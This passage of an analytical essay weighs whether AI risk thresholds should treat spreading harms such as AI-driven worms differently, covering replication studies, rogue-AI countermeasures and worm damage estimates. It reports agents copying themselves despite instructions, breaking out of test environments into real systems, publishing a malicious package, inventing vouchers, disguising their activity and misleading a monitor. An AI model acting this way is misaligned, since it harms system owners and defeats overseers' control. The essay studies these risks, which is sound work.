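How much this matters depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability s of getting past the safeguard, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If every success starts a large outbreak and the safeguard stops 99% of attempts, three attempts have a 3% chance of causing an outbreak and 300 have a 95% chance. Reducing the risk from 300 attempts to 10% would require a safeguard that lets through only about one attempt in 2,850.

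The argument for a stricter threshold is weak if very few people would try to release something that spreads. That may be the case, because attackers have released few major computer worms since 2004. If only three groups wanted to release a destructive worm, an imperfect safeguard would remove most of the risk. But worms became rare partly because they became harder to write, and a capable model could make them easier to write again and so lead more people to try.

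People can also try more than one model. If ten companies each had a safeguard that stopped 99% of attempts, someone who tried once at each company would have about a 10% chance of success. A capable enough open-weight model would make success nearly certain, because its users can remove its refusals. A company would then gain little by perfecting its safeguards, unless its model were considerably more capable than the open one.

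A model that can't help at all will fail however many people ask it, so this argument doesn't make weak models dangerous. It mainly supports stronger safeguards at the same threshold, particularly ones that reduce the number of attempts. Restricting a dangerous ability to verified users does this better than judging each request separately, because without verification a banned user can come back with a new account.

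Developers should set a lower success-rate threshold for replication than for a skill that has to succeed again each time to do more harm. Anthropic's first replication threshold was a 50% success rate on test tasks. An agent that replicates in 5% of attempts falls well below that, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The AI Security Institute's standard of one success in ten tries is lenient for an ordinary skill, but it is closer to what matters for something that spreads, which is whether it ever succeeds.

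### Recalling something that spreads

Developers can correct many mistakes after release by retraining a model, changing its filters or withdrawing it. Karnofsky left fraud off his list because he expected a similar correction, with early losses giving banks time to respond.

The developer of an open-weight model can't control a worm that runs the model on hijacked machines. Guan and colleagues call refusals, content filters and usage limits "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm, because it never contacts an AI company. The model also runs on many of the infected machines, so taking one offline doesn't stop the spread. Zhou and Freeman likewise argue that replicators on household devices would have no central point to shut off. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, thinks that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers, Landymore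 reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

When a decision is irreversible, it is worth giving up more to get information beforehand. Suppose a model brings benefits of $30 million a month but has a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage a month. Another month of testing would reveal the flaw. If the developer could recall the model a month after release, testing would avoid an expected loss of $20 million, which doesn't justify delaying $30 million of benefits. If the flaw were equally likely and did the same damage each month, but the damage would continue for a year, testing would avoid an expected loss of $240 million, which does justify the delay.

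Most worms have no central off switch, but defenders have still limited several of them by making machines harder to reach and infect. The same measures can work against an AI worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a worm like Toronto's might keep running after its original attacker had gone, and lists ways to block its routes: dividing networks into segments, cancelling stolen login details, isolating infected machines and patching.

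Dividing a network into segments lowers R. Suppose an infected machine can reach 32 others and infects two of them before someone removes it. If the owner divides the network so that each machine can reach only eight others, and infections fall in proportion, R drops from 2 to 0.5. Guan and colleagues describe their undivided test network as a worst case and say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm.

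They also report that the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. It left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who compared Palisade's test machines to jelly, similarly says that sending a large model of 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be very easy to notice.

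Defenders may not keep these advantages. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware to leave defenders less time, and an attacker could design a worm to hide. Small models on household devices would also be harder to notice, since they need less data and hardly anyone monitors devices like TV boxes.

### Stopping a rogue AI

The outlook is much worse if local defences fail and a highly capable AI system spreads around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

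| Measure | Intended effect | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the computers the AI runs on | Buildings may protect the computers, power grids may fail, and other nuclear states may retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can't spread further or coordinate its copies | Traffic can take too many other routes, society depends on the internet, and existing copies keep running |
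| Releasing programs that copy themselves and use up computing power | The AI runs short of computing power | The AI may adapt, and people may struggle to remove the programs afterwards |
| Releasing an AI that hunts and deletes the rogue one | Copies disappear from infected machines | Strict controls may make it too weak, while loose ones may create a second rogue AI |

Vermeer doesn't expect any of these measures to be reliable. Covering just a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse might take about 150 nuclear explosions. The internet would be hard to shut down because it has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and many companies also have private links. Vermeer thinks AI tools have a better chance, partly because a defending AI could use whole data centres while the rogue one would have to steal its computing power. But these tools are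 still speculative, and the 2003 worm Welchia is a discouraging precedent. It deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the missing security patch, but its own traffic disrupted networks.

Vermeer's study considers an extreme case, in which an AI system is deeply connected to important infrastructure, can survive without people to maintain it and threatens humanity on a large scale. The Toronto worm is nothing like this. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, despite calling them likely to be critical. The study therefore gives little reason to think an ordinary AI worm would be unstoppable, but good reason not to count on a global last resort.

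*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If it would be impossible, people have to invest in resilience beforehand, so that the AI has fewer systems to attack. An incident could presumably move from the first category to the second if nobody acted early enough.

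METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers a less extreme case. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden groups of computers run by AI agents with expert hacking skills. But METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, defined as more than 10,000 H100s (powerful data-centre chips) or the equivalent. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR gave a specific threshold for this threat a lower priority and focused on testing general autonomy and adaptation. That choice is reasonable if the agents probably wouldn't reach a dangerous scale, since agents that are hard to shut down may still do little harm if they operate on few computers.

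A model is easiest to stop before it leaves its developer's computers. Even there, a system may run on many machines with "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI now has an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

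Monitoring is still far from reliable. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each attack ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, Axios reports. A developer that relied on monitors like these to stop a model from copying itself outside the developer's systems would be taking a considerable risk.

Chips could provide another point of control. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Governments could then cut off a rogue system's computing power, but they would have to agree to build the mechanism into all advanced chips. The mechanism wouldn't affect chips already in use, and a model that runs on TV boxes wouldn't need advanced chips.

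Governments can also plan their response before an incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that emergency protocols could help reduce the risk. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. If a worm takes five days to reach half a network, officials could easily spend much of that time trying to identify its source unless they had already agreed who could order machines offline.

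Irreversibility supports a stricter threshold for publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. It also supports stronger security and monitoring for a model that stays on its developer's servers, once the model might be able to copy itself out. The evidence mostly favours responding faster to worms that spread over days, since ordinary defences still work if people use them in time.

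### The argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues make a more radical argument, which would apply even if a disaster were very unlikely. They borrow the idea of ruin from probability theory and insurance. Ruin differs from an ordinary large loss because it leaves no chance of recovery. A gambler who has lost everything can't win it back by playing on, and an extinct species doesn't return.

Taleb and colleagues start from the fact that even a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. If each risky decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the total chance passes 50% after about 7,000 decisions. Because ruin is permanent, they also treat its harm as infinite, so any probability above zero outweighs any finite benefit. And people can't wait for evidence, since it would arrive only with the disaster.

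Taleb and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a system is connected enough for harm to spread through all of it, even when they can't estimate the probability of that harm. They therefore demand near-certainty that an action is safe if its harm could spread everywhere, but not if the harm would stay local.

The claim about repeated risks holds only if the chance of ruin doesn't fall quickly over time. If developers learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next one, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000. Developers probably don't learn that fast while models keep becoming more capable. But settling this would require evidence, and the argument was supposed to work without it.

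Treating the loss as infinite causes a bigger problem, because it makes a 1 in 10 chance of ruin look no worse than a 1 in a billion chance. The expected loss is infinite in both cases. A developer who reduced the chance from 2% to 1% would get no credit, even though most safeguards can only reduce a risk.

The best-known objection to strong precautionary principles comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they forbid inaction as well as action, because doing nothing also carries risks. For example, banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but allow malaria to spread. Such a principle seems to provide clear guidance only when people overlook some of the risks.

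Taleb and colleagues say their version avoids this paralysis because it applies only to ruin. This answers most of Sunstein's examples well, since neither choice in them threatens the whole world. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

The answer is less convincing for AI, because releasing a model and withholding it might both carry some chance of ruin. A model that could help someone design a contagious virus might also speed up work on vaccines. If withholding it made an uncontrollable pandemic even slightly more likely, the argument would rule out withholding it too. Choosing would then require comparing the probabilities, as in ordinary risk analysis.

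Most harms that spread also fall far short of ruin. The world economy absorbed the roughly $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, for example. An engineered pandemic or a rogue AI of the kind Vermeer describes could more plausibly cause ruin. If developers took the demand for near-certainty literally, they would have to set the thresholds for those dangers at almost no capability, because current tests can't establish safety with anything close to that confidence.

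If a mistake could be both global and permanent, developers should leave a wide margin for errors in their tests. This supports a lower threshold for help with contagious pathogens that could cause a catastrophic pandemic, but not for help with computer worms in general, since people have recovered from every worm so far.

### Attackers' and defenders' costs

Attackers have usually had to choose between tailoring an attack and reaching many victims. A skilled team can study one company and find a way in, but each further company takes more work. A traditional worm can reach thousands of machines with almost no extra work, but only if they have the flaws its author chose. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm removes this trade-off because it works out an attack for each machine and uses its victims' computers to do so. They put the attacker's cost for each extra victim at zero.

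Defenders pay for every machine they protect. If checking and patching one machine costs $50, a company with 10,000 machines pays $500,000, however little the attacker spends. Guan and colleagues expect attackers to target machines that were never worth a skilled person's time, even if those machines are useful only for launching the next attack.

The attacker also loses nothing when an attack fails. In *Import AI 467*, Clark puts the Toronto worm's success rate for a complete attack at about 37%. At that rate, five independent tries would have a 90% chance of at least one success. The worm's tries are probably not fully independent, since every copy uses the same model and may make the same mistakes.

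This difference in cost is less new than it sounds, because traditional worms also infected extra machines at almost no cost, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody still has to build the worm and risk arrest. Stolen computing power is free but limited, which is one reason the Toronto worm spread slowly. Low costs also don't guarantee a profit, since WannaCry spread widely but collected little in ransom.

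Defenders can also reuse their work across many machines, as when a software company writes one patch and sends it to millions of customers. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own program to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. Clark thinks people may need to release protective AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells, although the agents could get out of control, as Vermeer's defensive AI might.

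When a harm spreads, it may be harder to get device owners to act. Someone whose TV box carries a worm may notice only slow streaming while the box attacks other people's machines, so they have little reason to pay for better security, even if everyone else would benefit. Rules that require manufacturers to provide automatic updates would address this more directly than a capability threshold.

A stricter threshold would also come too late for models that are already public. The Toronto worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which nobody can withdraw. A stricter threshold could keep attackers from getting more capable models, but the difference in cost would remain as long as many machines were easy to break into.

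The cost argument therefore mainly supports responding faster. WannaCry's victims had about two months to install Microsoft's patch, whereas Guan and colleagues say their worm can exploit newly published flaws within hours. Companies would need to install urgent patches much sooner, automatically where possible. AI developers could help by giving defenders early access to a new model, so that defenders can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get access too.

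## Why might spread be the wrong place to draw the line?

Faster patching would do little about most cybercrime losses, because the victims usually send the money themselves. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, recorded $20.877 billion in losses in 2025. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion, criminals posing as business contacts by email for $3 billion, and fake technical support for $2.1 billion. These three kinds of deception, none of which has to copy itself, made up about two-thirds of the total.

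### Bounded harms add up

The losses reported for 2025 were about twice the cost of NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti put at roughly $10 billion. NotPetya was also a single attack, while fraud causes losses every year. Reported losses rose 26% from 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, and an unknown number of victims never file a report. On this record, a developer who guarded against worms but neglected fraud would be overlooking the larger source of losses.

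The two totals measure different things, however. Fraud losses are mostly money that passed from victims to criminals, while most of NotPetya's measured cost was lost business, which the FBI's figures often miss. According to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, ransomware victims reported only $32.3 million in losses to the FBI in 2025, and many left out downtime and repairs. NotPetya's total would be far lower if its victims had counted their losses the same way.

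Most of the $20.877 billion also had no reported connection with AI. Complaints that involved AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4%. The worst case that Halstead and Righetti found plausible for a worm was about $100 billion in damage. If AI raised the yearly chance of such a worm by one percentage point, it would add $1 billion a year in expected damage, more than all the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025. To match all reported cybercrime, it would have to raise the chance by about 21 points.

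Institutions also get repeated chances to respond to fraud, as Karnofsky expected. In 2025, an FBI team tried to recover $1.16 billion from 3,900 attempted thefts and froze 58% of it. But total losses grew by a quarter, so a gradual harm won't necessarily correct itself. Fraud deserves more attention than it gets in most frontier safety frameworks. That doesn't make spreading harms less dangerous, and the two need different safeguards.

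*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) takes the idea of accumulation much further. Discussions of existential risk usually concern a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly wipes out humanity or ruins its future. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path to the same end, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a major effect.

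Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI-driven trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts set off a financial crash and riots. Governments are too weak and distrusted to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

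Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example illustrates connectedness well, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to play down spread, because the disruption began with a contagious virus.

The 2040 story is a thought experiment with no probabilities attached, and Kasirzadeh leaves where the critical levels lie to later work. If she is right, though, no capability threshold for a single model would catch the problem, whether the threshold concerned spread or anything else. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, together with central oversight of the most advanced AI. These measures would supplement a stricter rule for spreading harms.

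### Catastrophes that happen once

The power grid attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't need to copy itself. A rule about self-copying could miss an attacker who used a model to break into a few control centres and cut off electricity to millions of people. The failure might cascade, since one failed power station can overload others, but it stops at the edge of the connected grid. Explosions and poisons can also kill many people without spreading.

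Existing rules such as California's SB 53 partly deal with this by setting thresholds based on the size of the harm. Regulators could add a threshold for spread, so that the rules cover both self-propagating harms such as computer worms and large bounded harms such as power grid failures.

The best arguments for a separate threshold also apply to some harms that don't spread, which is a harder problem for its supporters. Suppose an attacker tries to enter five control centres and has a 50% chance at each. If a blackout requires entering all five, the attacker has a 3% chance of causing one, and a safeguard that halves the chance at each centre cuts this to 0.1%. If entering any one centre is enough, the same safeguard only reduces the chance of a blackout from 97% to 76%. The safeguard's effect depends on how many successes the attacker needs, even though nothing spreads in either case. Deaths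 from a blackout are also as irreversible as deaths from a pandemic.

Harm that spreads can grow far beyond what the attacker planned or the first victims lost. But spreading can also take time, which gives defenders a chance to stop it. They had days to respond to some worms, whereas a successful attack on a power grid may do its damage before anyone knows about it. Prevention therefore matters even more for such sudden attacks than for a slow worm.

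Separate AI agents can also make the same mistake at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents began building a game together, and 18 of them independently chose the same name for their part of the project. The company warns that when many agents run on similar models in similar situations, an isolated error can become a failure of the whole system. If thousands of businesses used one model to manage their equipment, a single flaw in the model could affect all of them at once, and a test for self-copying would not detect it.

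### Copying that hurts nobody

Companies copy software constantly. When a website gets busy, its owner starts more copies of the program that runs it, and shuts them down when demand falls. An AI agent in charge of a service might reasonably do the same.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how 21 models behaved in this kind of situation. They ran the agents on Kubernetes, a common system for managing many copies of a program across a group of computers. In the first task, an agent had to keep its own service working properly as requests piled up. Nobody told it to make copies, but that was the obvious solution. Each model had ten trials.

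Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72b both copied their service and fixed the overload in all ten trials. Claude made 20 copies in total and never more than it needed, while Qwen made 66 and too many every time. A test that only measured whether a model could replicate would have given them the same score.

Even Qwen's extra copies hurt nobody, since they ran on computers the researchers had provided. Claude's copies weren't full replicas, because Zhang and colleagues reached Claude and the other closed models over the internet. The agent copied its service, but the model stayed on its developer's servers.

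So copying alone is a poor reason for strict safeguards. It becomes harmful when it uses up something other people need, which can happen without hostile intent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. The Morris worm also did much of its damage by using up computing capacity.

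Permission is a clearer place to draw the line than spread. An agent that installs itself on a stranger's computer wrongs that person with its first copy, even though an agent that adds two copies on its owner's servers is only doing its job. A rule against unauthorised copying would still allow ordinary computing, and it would be easier to defend than the Beijing scientists' red line if that line forbids even the ability to copy.

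Models don't always obey such a limit. When Zhang and colleagues added an instruction not to use any of the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials instead of 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself completely. Qwen3-32b, running without a separate reasoning step, still copied itself in 90%. The paper says the Claude models all stopped, but its results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in every trial.

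The researchers then told the agents that they would be shut down if they failed. They describe o4-mini's response as a worrying sign that self-preservation can override a restriction. Its copying rate rose from 20% to 30%, or from two trials to three, which could easily be chance.

### The same model on a different network

How far an agent spreads depends partly on how many of the machines it tries to enter are vulnerable. An agent that tries 20 machines before someone removes it has a reproduction number (R) of 0.4 if one machine in 50 is vulnerable, and 4 if one in five is. A threshold based only on the model seems to leave out this difference.

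A model's surroundings can change its behaviour as well as its chances of success. In their second task, Zhang and colleagues instructed the agent to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources. The agent could do this by starting a separate group of copies that the process wasn't shrinking, which the researchers call an escape.

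| Model | Made copies, busy service | Made too many, busy service | Made copies, shrinking service | Made too many, shrinking service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 went from the most careful model to the least careful, and Qwen-2.5-72b did the reverse. With only ten trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 25%, but chance can't plausibly explain a jump from 0% to 90%.

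Zhang and colleagues interpret the second task as a threat to the agent's survival. A simpler explanation is that the agents were told to keep a service running, and copying themselves was a way to do it. Their instructions didn't mention copying, but they also didn't specify how many copies were enough. The results are good evidence that context changes how much a model copies itself, but much weaker evidence that any of these models wanted to survive.

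The effect of letting models reason before they act, which the paper recommends, also depends on the task. Reasoning reduced the share of trials in which Qwen3-32b made too many copies from 100% to 80% when the service was busy, but increased it from 40% to 70% when the service was shrinking.

Developers can respond to the environment objection by testing a model on several kinds of network, then setting the threshold according to the least secure kind it is likely to encounter. This is reasonable for an open-weight model, because its developer can't control where people run it. It would be too strict for a model that only runs on monitored servers. The objection is therefore a good reason to have different rules for publishing a model's weights and for offering access to it. It is a weaker reason to ignore spread, since there are many badly defended networks, and a model that spreads only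 on those could still spread to many of them.

### What agents do without being told to copy

The ability to replicate matters more if models might use it unprompted. The best evidence so far on whether they would comes from tests in which people gave agents some other goal and watched how the agents pursued it.

In one of its August 2026 tests, Anthropic instructed three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others. Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours.

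Nobody told the agents to fight, but in tests of every model, they began treating each other as saboteurs. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised some of their code. Anthropic describes the result as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

Only the malware copied itself, not the models. Anthropic reports how the conflicts ended but gives no separate rate for self-replicating code. Some agents gave up, and others won by force. About 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. More capable models weren't reliably more restrained, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

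The test shows that agents may write something self-propagating to achieve an ordinary goal. It also made conflict very likely by giving three agents incompatible orders and no person to ask. A company could avoid most of this by giving its agents compatible instructions.

OpenAI (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) all describe hacking exercises in which other agents went beyond the test and entered real computer systems. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

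| Tester | What the testers set up | What the models did beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A hacking test with no direct internet access | Broke out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face to get the answers |
| Anthropic | An attack on a fictional target, with instructions saying there was no internet access, although a mistake had left it open | Entered the systems of real organisations |
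| AISI | An attack on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately allowed | Targeted real people and a real open-source project |

The testers had asked for hacking in every case, but not for attacks on these targets. Anthropic also didn't specify in its prompts which systems were off limits. The company first found three incidents among about 141,000 test runs, and found a fourth in a later search.

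In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library for the programming language Python. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. All 15 had downloaded it from PyPI, so it did not pass from one victim to the next.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational mistakes, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) revised this view in September, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

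In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the newer models wrote, before doing anything harmful, that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These rates are less reliable than they look, because the runs influenced each other and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

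That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the testers had given it a hard task, which in some runs looked impossible because of an error in the instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", a good name for granting a request by means nobody wanted.

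None of these accounts describes a model copying its own weights to another computer, and Anthropic says Claude didn't do so in the first three incidents. In all four, Anthropic found no cooperation between agents, no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done.

AISI's case was worse in two of these respects. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. The incidents came closest to self-propagation here, because one agent's work helped later ones, much as notes helped later generations in Anthropic's replication experiment.

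The incidents are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of any drive to replicate. The two could still be connected, since a model that will break into a stranger's system to finish a task might also copy itself there if that helped. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests did copy themselves when it was useful.

### Reasons for calm

AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, and stresses that it saw only a small number of events under unusual conditions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. It later tested those safeguards and found that one set would have blocked its three main incidents. A separate monitor, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that it was in a simulation was persuasive enough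 to mislead the monitor.

Outside experts were also fairly calm about Palisade's replication study. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who leads innovation at HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had performed "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". He thought that a model as powerful as Mythos needs too much computing power to feasibly copy itself yet, and he considered ransomware and stolen login details more urgent.

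Watkins's point about computing power is convincing for the largest models but less reassuring about smaller ones, such as the model behind the Toronto worm. "A worm with a planner" is a fair description of the system, but worms without planners have done billions of dollars in damage. Casanova-Mazet himself thought the rapid improvement was new, even if the techniques were not.

### A line that models may already have crossed

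Open-weight models have already copied themselves in the Fudan and Palisade experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' first task, nine of the 13 model configurations in the main results copied themselves in every trial, and the other four did so in at least 70% of trials. If the threshold is the ability to make a working copy under easy conditions, most current models probably exceed it. The threshold would then not separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and a developer who applied it would have to restrict nearly every model.

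A developer might instead see no point in holding back a new model whose most worrying ability is already available for free.

This conclusion goes too far, because "able to replicate" covers a wide range. Suppose an existing open-weight model has an R of 0.3 on ordinary company networks, and a new one would have an R of 1.2. Both can copy themselves, but the first would infect an average of 1.4 machines per release before dying out, while the second could keep spreading. The new model's uplift would be very large even though it had no ability that the old one lacked.

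A model could instead cross the threshold only if it can break into well-maintained machines and keep its copies running while defenders try to remove them. Evaluators have started to make their tests harder. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for example, adds a test of replication when resources are scarce.

Propensity might also separate models with the same ability, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b in the busy-service task. But their order reversed in the next task, so low propensity in one setting does little to guarantee restraint in another. For an open-weight model, low propensity offers even less protection, because anyone who wants to release a worm can retrain the model or tell it to spread.

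Raising a threshold just as models reach it invites suspicion, especially when the company that set it also wants to release the models. A developer could reduce this suspicion by stating in advance what level of harm the threshold represents. It could then replace a test that proved too easy without changing how much danger it was willing to accept.

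## Can the risk of a spreading harm be measured well enough to set a threshold?

To state in advance what level of harm a threshold represents, a developer has to convert a test result into an estimate of damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is the fullest attempt to do this for a harm that spreads. In it, Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI made them easier to build. They consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and count only economic losses.

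### From attackers to expected damage

Halstead and Righetti divide potential attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class, they estimate capability (the chance that a randomly chosen attacker could build and release such a worm within a year) and willingness (the chance that at least one attacker in the class would do so if able). Capability has two parts, because an attacker needs both an elite exploit and the skill to turn it into a working worm.

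The table gives their median estimates alongside those of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) whom they surveyed.

| Class of attacker | Approximate number | Willing (GovAI / experts / forecasters) | Could build an elite exploit | Could do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
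| Professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 10–50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Leading state such as the US, China or Russia | 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

A class's chance of launching an attack in a year, p, is its capability multiplied by its willingness. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅). With GovAI's medians, p is about 1.3% for states such as North Korea, and the combined chance for all five classes is about 4%. If an attack would cost between $10 billion and $150 billion, the expected damage is $400 million to $6 billion a year.

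Halstead and Righetti then repeat the calculation for a hypothetical test result in which access to the best AI lets 25% of professional hackers find flaws and build elite exploits within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit must work on more than 10 million systems. The US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year on the exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti assume that anyone can download the AI without safeguards, and they leave out any benefit to defenders.

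Reaching this level would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Uncertainty about the cost of an attack could account for that whole range. A ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of an attack adds $1 billion if the attack costs $10 billion, and $10 billion if it costs $100 billion. Halstead and Righetti count only the first attack because they found it too difficult to model how that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators.

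Survey respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. When they assumed AI had reached the 25% level, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of the year's expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

So respondents expected billions of dollars in damage a year even without the new ability. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost perhaps $11 billion to $14 billion, which averages about $0.7 billion a year over 2005 to 2023. Respondents may have been right to estimate well above that average, since one worst-case worm could do more damage than decades of ordinary ones, but past losses can't confirm their figure.

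### A small and divided panel

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people to take part. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in summer 2025, and 13 superforecasters and only four experts answered the second the following winter. The survey estimates in the table come from the second round, so each expert median is the midpoint between the middle two experts' answers.

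The team surveyed experts it could easily reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out GovAI's own estimates, so those estimates could not steer them, but they could not discuss their reasoning with each other. Many questions concerned hypothetical situations, so nobody will be able to check those answers against real outcomes.

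Respondents mostly agreed that individual hackers are willing but unable and that leading states are able, but they disagreed much more about the attackers in between. Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of small experienced teams at 4%, partly because no criminal group is known to have released a worm it expected to cause national or global destruction. The median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to build an elite exploit, while several others gave them more than 50%.

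These differences have a large effect on the baseline, which is the chance of a major worm in a year without any new AI ability. With each group's medians in the formula, it is about 4% for GovAI, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. (Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median could give different results.) The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use has no major worm in the six years after 2017. The chance of that is 77% at GovAI's rate but only 6% at the experts' rate, so the experts' estimates look too high unless the danger has grown since.

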